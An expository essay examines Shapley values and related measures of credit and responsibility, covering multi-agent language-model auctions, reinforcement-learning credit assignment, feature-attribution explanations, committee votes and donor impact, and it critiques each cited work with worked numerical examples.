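Deletion is easier to interpret when each agent can do the whole job. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four versions of the language model Qwen3, from small to large, compete for tasks. Each agent submits a plan, all four score the plans, and the agent whose plan best balances quality and cost carries it out. Cheaper agents that lose can look up similar past auctions in a shared memory and submit a better plan. The system solved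 more search and coding tasks than the largest agent did alone, and cost 35% less.

To calculate Shapley values, Alazraki and colleagues ran the system with every group of agents, excluding the others from bidding, scoring and the shared memory. The remaining agents could still learn from the auctions they took part in. The shared memory lowered the largest agent's share of the total value at all five difficulty levels for both kinds of task. On the hardest coding tasks, its share fell from 65.8% to 30.4%, while the system's success rate rose from 24.1% to 26.1%. If these are shares of the success rate, the largest agent's value fell from about 16 percentage points to 8.

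The largest model was the same with and without the memory. Its value fell because the others became better at working without it, just as the owner of a scarce right-hand glove becomes less valuable when someone brings another. The drop is useful for deciding which models to pay for, but it doesn't mean the model lost ability.

Alazraki and colleagues also noticed that without the memory, the largest agent had the highest value even where the system did not choose it most often. They conclude that it must have helped by scoring other agents' plans. They may be right, but the system could also have chosen it mainly on tasks that the other agents would have failed. Removing it only from the scoring would distinguish between the two explanations. A developer also cannot tell from its 30.4% share how much worse the full system would do without it, though the runs used to calculate that share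 do show this.

Measuring every group takes much more computation as teams grow. In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead train a function on past interactions to estimate what each group's actions are worth. They divide half of the reward equally and half by Shapley values, which they compare to a basic salary with a bonus. This split is the egalitarian Shapley value with w equal to 1/2.

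Ding and colleagues claim that in games with increasing returns this division is always in the core, so no group would do better by leaving. But if one agent can earn 1 alone and the other never adds anything, their rule gives the first agent only 3/4, so it would do better by leaving. The mistake matters little for training, because software agents can't leave. They report that their agents outperformed rival methods on three sets of simulated control tasks. That is good evidence that the rewards help agents to learn, but agents can learn well from rewards that differ from their actual effects. The estimates are likely to be least reliable for groups unlike any in the data.

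### Missing inputs to a model

Researchers had already faced this problem when using Shapley values to explain the predictions of a single model. The players are the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and postcode, and a group's worth is the prediction when only the inputs in that group are known. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises the two usual ways of filling in the unknown inputs.

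Suppose half of a lender's applicants are rich and live in one postcode, and the other half are poor and live in another. A model gives rich applicants a score of 1 and poor applicants 0, and it reads only their income. A rich applicant scores 1/2 above the average. If we fill in a missing income with what we would expect from the postcode, the postcode alone predicts a score of 1. Income and postcode then get 1/4 of credit each, although the model never reads the postcode. If we draw the missing income at random from all applicants, income gets the whole 1/2 and the postcode gets nothing.

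Someone investigating discrimination may want to credit inputs that the model doesn't read, because a lender can use one fact about people in place of another. But the credit then depends on which inputs we list. If we add a second area code that always matches the postcode, income's value falls from 1/4 to 1/6, much as Alice's share fell when Bob brought in Carol.

Random draws avoid this, but they create applicants who don't exist, such as rich people in the poor postcode. A model may produce strange results for cases unlike those it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real applicants but not against the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

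Some researchers replied by adding causal information. In 2019 Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In 2020 Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed setting the known inputs by intervention and letting the others respond as they would in the world. The table gives the values for a rich applicant if income determines where people live.

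| How we supply missing inputs | Model reads only income | Model reads only postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Expect them from the known inputs | Income 1/4, postcode 1/4 | Income 1/4, postcode 1/4 |
| Draw them at random | Income 1/2, postcode 0 | Income 0, postcode 1/2 |
| Expect them from the known inputs, with causes first | Income 1/2, postcode 0 | Income 1/2, postcode 0 |
| Set the known inputs and let the others respond | Income 1/2, postcode 0 | Income 1/4, postcode 1/4 |

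The last two methods both give income credit for its effect through the postcode, without giving the postcode credit for an income it doesn't affect. But the causes-first method gives the postcode nothing even when it is the only input the model reads, while Heskes's method gives it half the credit. Both methods require us to know that income determines where people live and not the reverse. Kumar and colleagues consider this requirement a significant limitation of Frye's proposal, and it applies equally to Heskes's. But without some such knowledge, nobody can say what would happen if an applicant's income changed, so the requirement is not a reason to prefer the simpler methods for answering that question.

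Even a correct Shapley value may not help someone get a better score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, x, and a score of 2 − (x − 1)². If x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average score is 0. A person with x equal to 1 scores 2, so the input has a Shapley value of 2. The person might conclude that a higher x would be even better, but any change would lower the score. The Shapley value compares the person's score with the average and doesn't show how changing x would affect it.

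They also object that when a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, all the inputs get equal credit whatever their size. If the inputs are 10 and 1, each gets 5. The equal split is less strange than they suggest, because replacing either input with its average of zero reduces the product from 10 to 0. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know how much the product would change if one input or the other increased by 1.

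### A unanimous vote

An agent's average contribution across possible cases can also differ from its part in causing a particular outcome. Suppose three people with one vote each decide by majority and pass a motion 3–0. Nobody was decisive, because the motion would still have passed if any one of them had voted no. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped pass it.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a person's vote decisive. In a 3–0 vote, one other person would have to switch, so each voter's responsibility is 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch, so it is 1/6.

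| | Yes voter, 3–0 | Yes voter, 2–1 | No voter, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive? | No | Yes | No |
| Degree of responsibility for passing the motion | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 even for someone who voted against the motion, so it can't be that person's share in causing the motion to pass. The Banzhaf measure happens to equal the degree of responsibility in the 3–0 vote, but it stays the same however people vote.

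Responsibility also doesn't have a fixed total. It sums to 3/2 in the 3–0 vote and to 2 in the 2–1 vote. If the three committee members must split a $300 fine for an illegal decision, their shares must sum to 1, and $100 each is sensible. But a member who voted for the decision is not less guilty because the other two did too.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees suggested another measure in *Degrees of Causation* (2009). They start from an idea in legal philosophy that an action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. With three voters, any two yes votes are sufficient for a majority, and each is necessary to that pair, so all three votes in a 3–0 decision are causes. Braham and van Hees compare people's contributions by counting the sufficient sets to which each was necessary. Here each voter is necessary to two pairs, so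 each gets a share of 1/3.

These numbers match the Shapley-Shubik index, but they are calculated from the actual votes. The difference is clearer in the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes. If all three vote yes, A is necessary to the sets AB, AC and ABC, while B and C are each necessary to only one. The shares are then 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, the same as the normalised Banzhaf measure. If C votes no, the only sufficient set is AB, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets nothing. The Shapley-Shubik indices of A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in both cases.

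We may also want to judge people by what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame as a person's expected responsibility, given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Like the Shapley value, blame is an average over possible cases, but the cases and their probabilities come from the marksmen's beliefs.

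### Credit for donors

Donors often measure their impact by what would have happened without them. If a project saves 100 lives and needs two donors, 100 people would have died without either gift, so each donor can truthfully claim 100 lives. Those claims add up to 200 lives, twice the number saved. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) proposes crediting donors by Shapley values, which would credit each with 50 lives.

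One of Sempere's cases involves GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to a charity GiveWell also supported. GiveWell thought the charity should get about $6 million in total, while the donor was happy for it to get up to $8 million. If GiveWell counted the donor's million towards its target, it would direct a million less to the charity, and the gift would add nothing to the charity's budget. Sempere suggests that each side should keep what it could achieve alone and split the gain from cooperation equally with the other. If the donor had no good alternative, half of the million would go to the charity and half to GiveWell's next choice. This is a proposal for fair terms between two parties with different aims, and it doesn't depend on who caused what.

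Deciding where to give is a different problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented several rescue missions to show how people miscalculate the good they do. In one, four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners. You could join three others there, or save ten people alone elsewhere, in which case a fifth person would take your place. You should go elsewhere, because then 110 people live instead of 100. If we divided the hundred miners among the four people on the platform, you would get 25 for staying, which wrongly seems better than ten. Sempere counts the fifth person as a player too, which makes your Shapley value 28 if you go and 26 if you stay.

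In Parfit's second mission there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Now you should stay, since leaving would save fifty people instead of a hundred. Your Shapley value is 62.5 if you stay and 50 if you go, so it again favours the right choice. But in each mission the two choices differ only in how many people the group saves in total. Your value changes by an equal share of that difference, which is 10/5 in the first mission and 50/4 in the second. We need the totals to calculate the values, and we can already tell from the totals what you should do.

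In the third mission, five people stand on the platform although four are enough to save the miners. Sempere gives each a fifth of the credit if they all arrive together, but gives nothing to a fifth person who joins after seeing the other four. Any four could save the miners in either case, so the worths v(S) are the same. The latecomer gets nothing only if we treat the other four's decisions as already settled.

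The philosopher Toby Ord recommends treating known decisions this way in general. Suppose a project creates 15 units of good if two donors each give $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Each donor could instead create 10 units elsewhere. Before anyone has given, both should choose the alternatives, which create 20 units together. But if the other donor has already given to the project, your $1,000 would create 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. If you divided the project's benefit equally, you would credit yourself with only 7.5 units, choose the alternative, and create 5 fewer units of good.

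Sempere replies that a donor who always completes projects that others have started is easy to exploit. Someone could commit $1,000 to their favourite charity just to draw in your money. This risk is a good reason for a policy of sometimes refusing, but it doesn't change what your gift would do once the other donor has paid. If nobody is trying to manipulate you, Ord's advice is better.

Rewarding people for the difference their own actions make can also go wrong. Ozzie Gooen, who wrote part of Sempere's article, considers a case in which X kills someone and Y brings the victim back to life. Y's action saves a life, while X's makes no difference because Y would undo it. If we paid them on this basis, they could repeat the sequence a hundred times and collect Y's reward each time. If a life is worth 100, X's Shapley value is −50 and Y's is 50, so together they would gain nothing if paid by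 Shapley value.

That is an advantage when we assign rewards, but it can give strange results when we assign guilt. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each has a Shapley value of half a death. Sempere is unsure whether this is satisfactory and asks how we would divide a bounty on the victim. Splitting the bounty equally seems right, but a court should not halve a murderer's sentence because someone else also fired.

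Sempere also lists ways in which Shapley values fail as a measure of credit. They don't account for intentions, and they give a group more credit for splitting into more organisations when each part is necessary. They can also reward people who contribute very little effort. Suppose a charitable project needs $1,000 and a hundred hours of work. Peter hears about it and phones Anna, who provides all the money and does all the work. If neither would have acted without the other, each gets half the credit, and Peter would still get half if he had provided half the money and done half the work. The equal values correctly reflect that the project needed both people. Anyone who thinks Anna deserves more is counting the money and work she put in, which v does not include.
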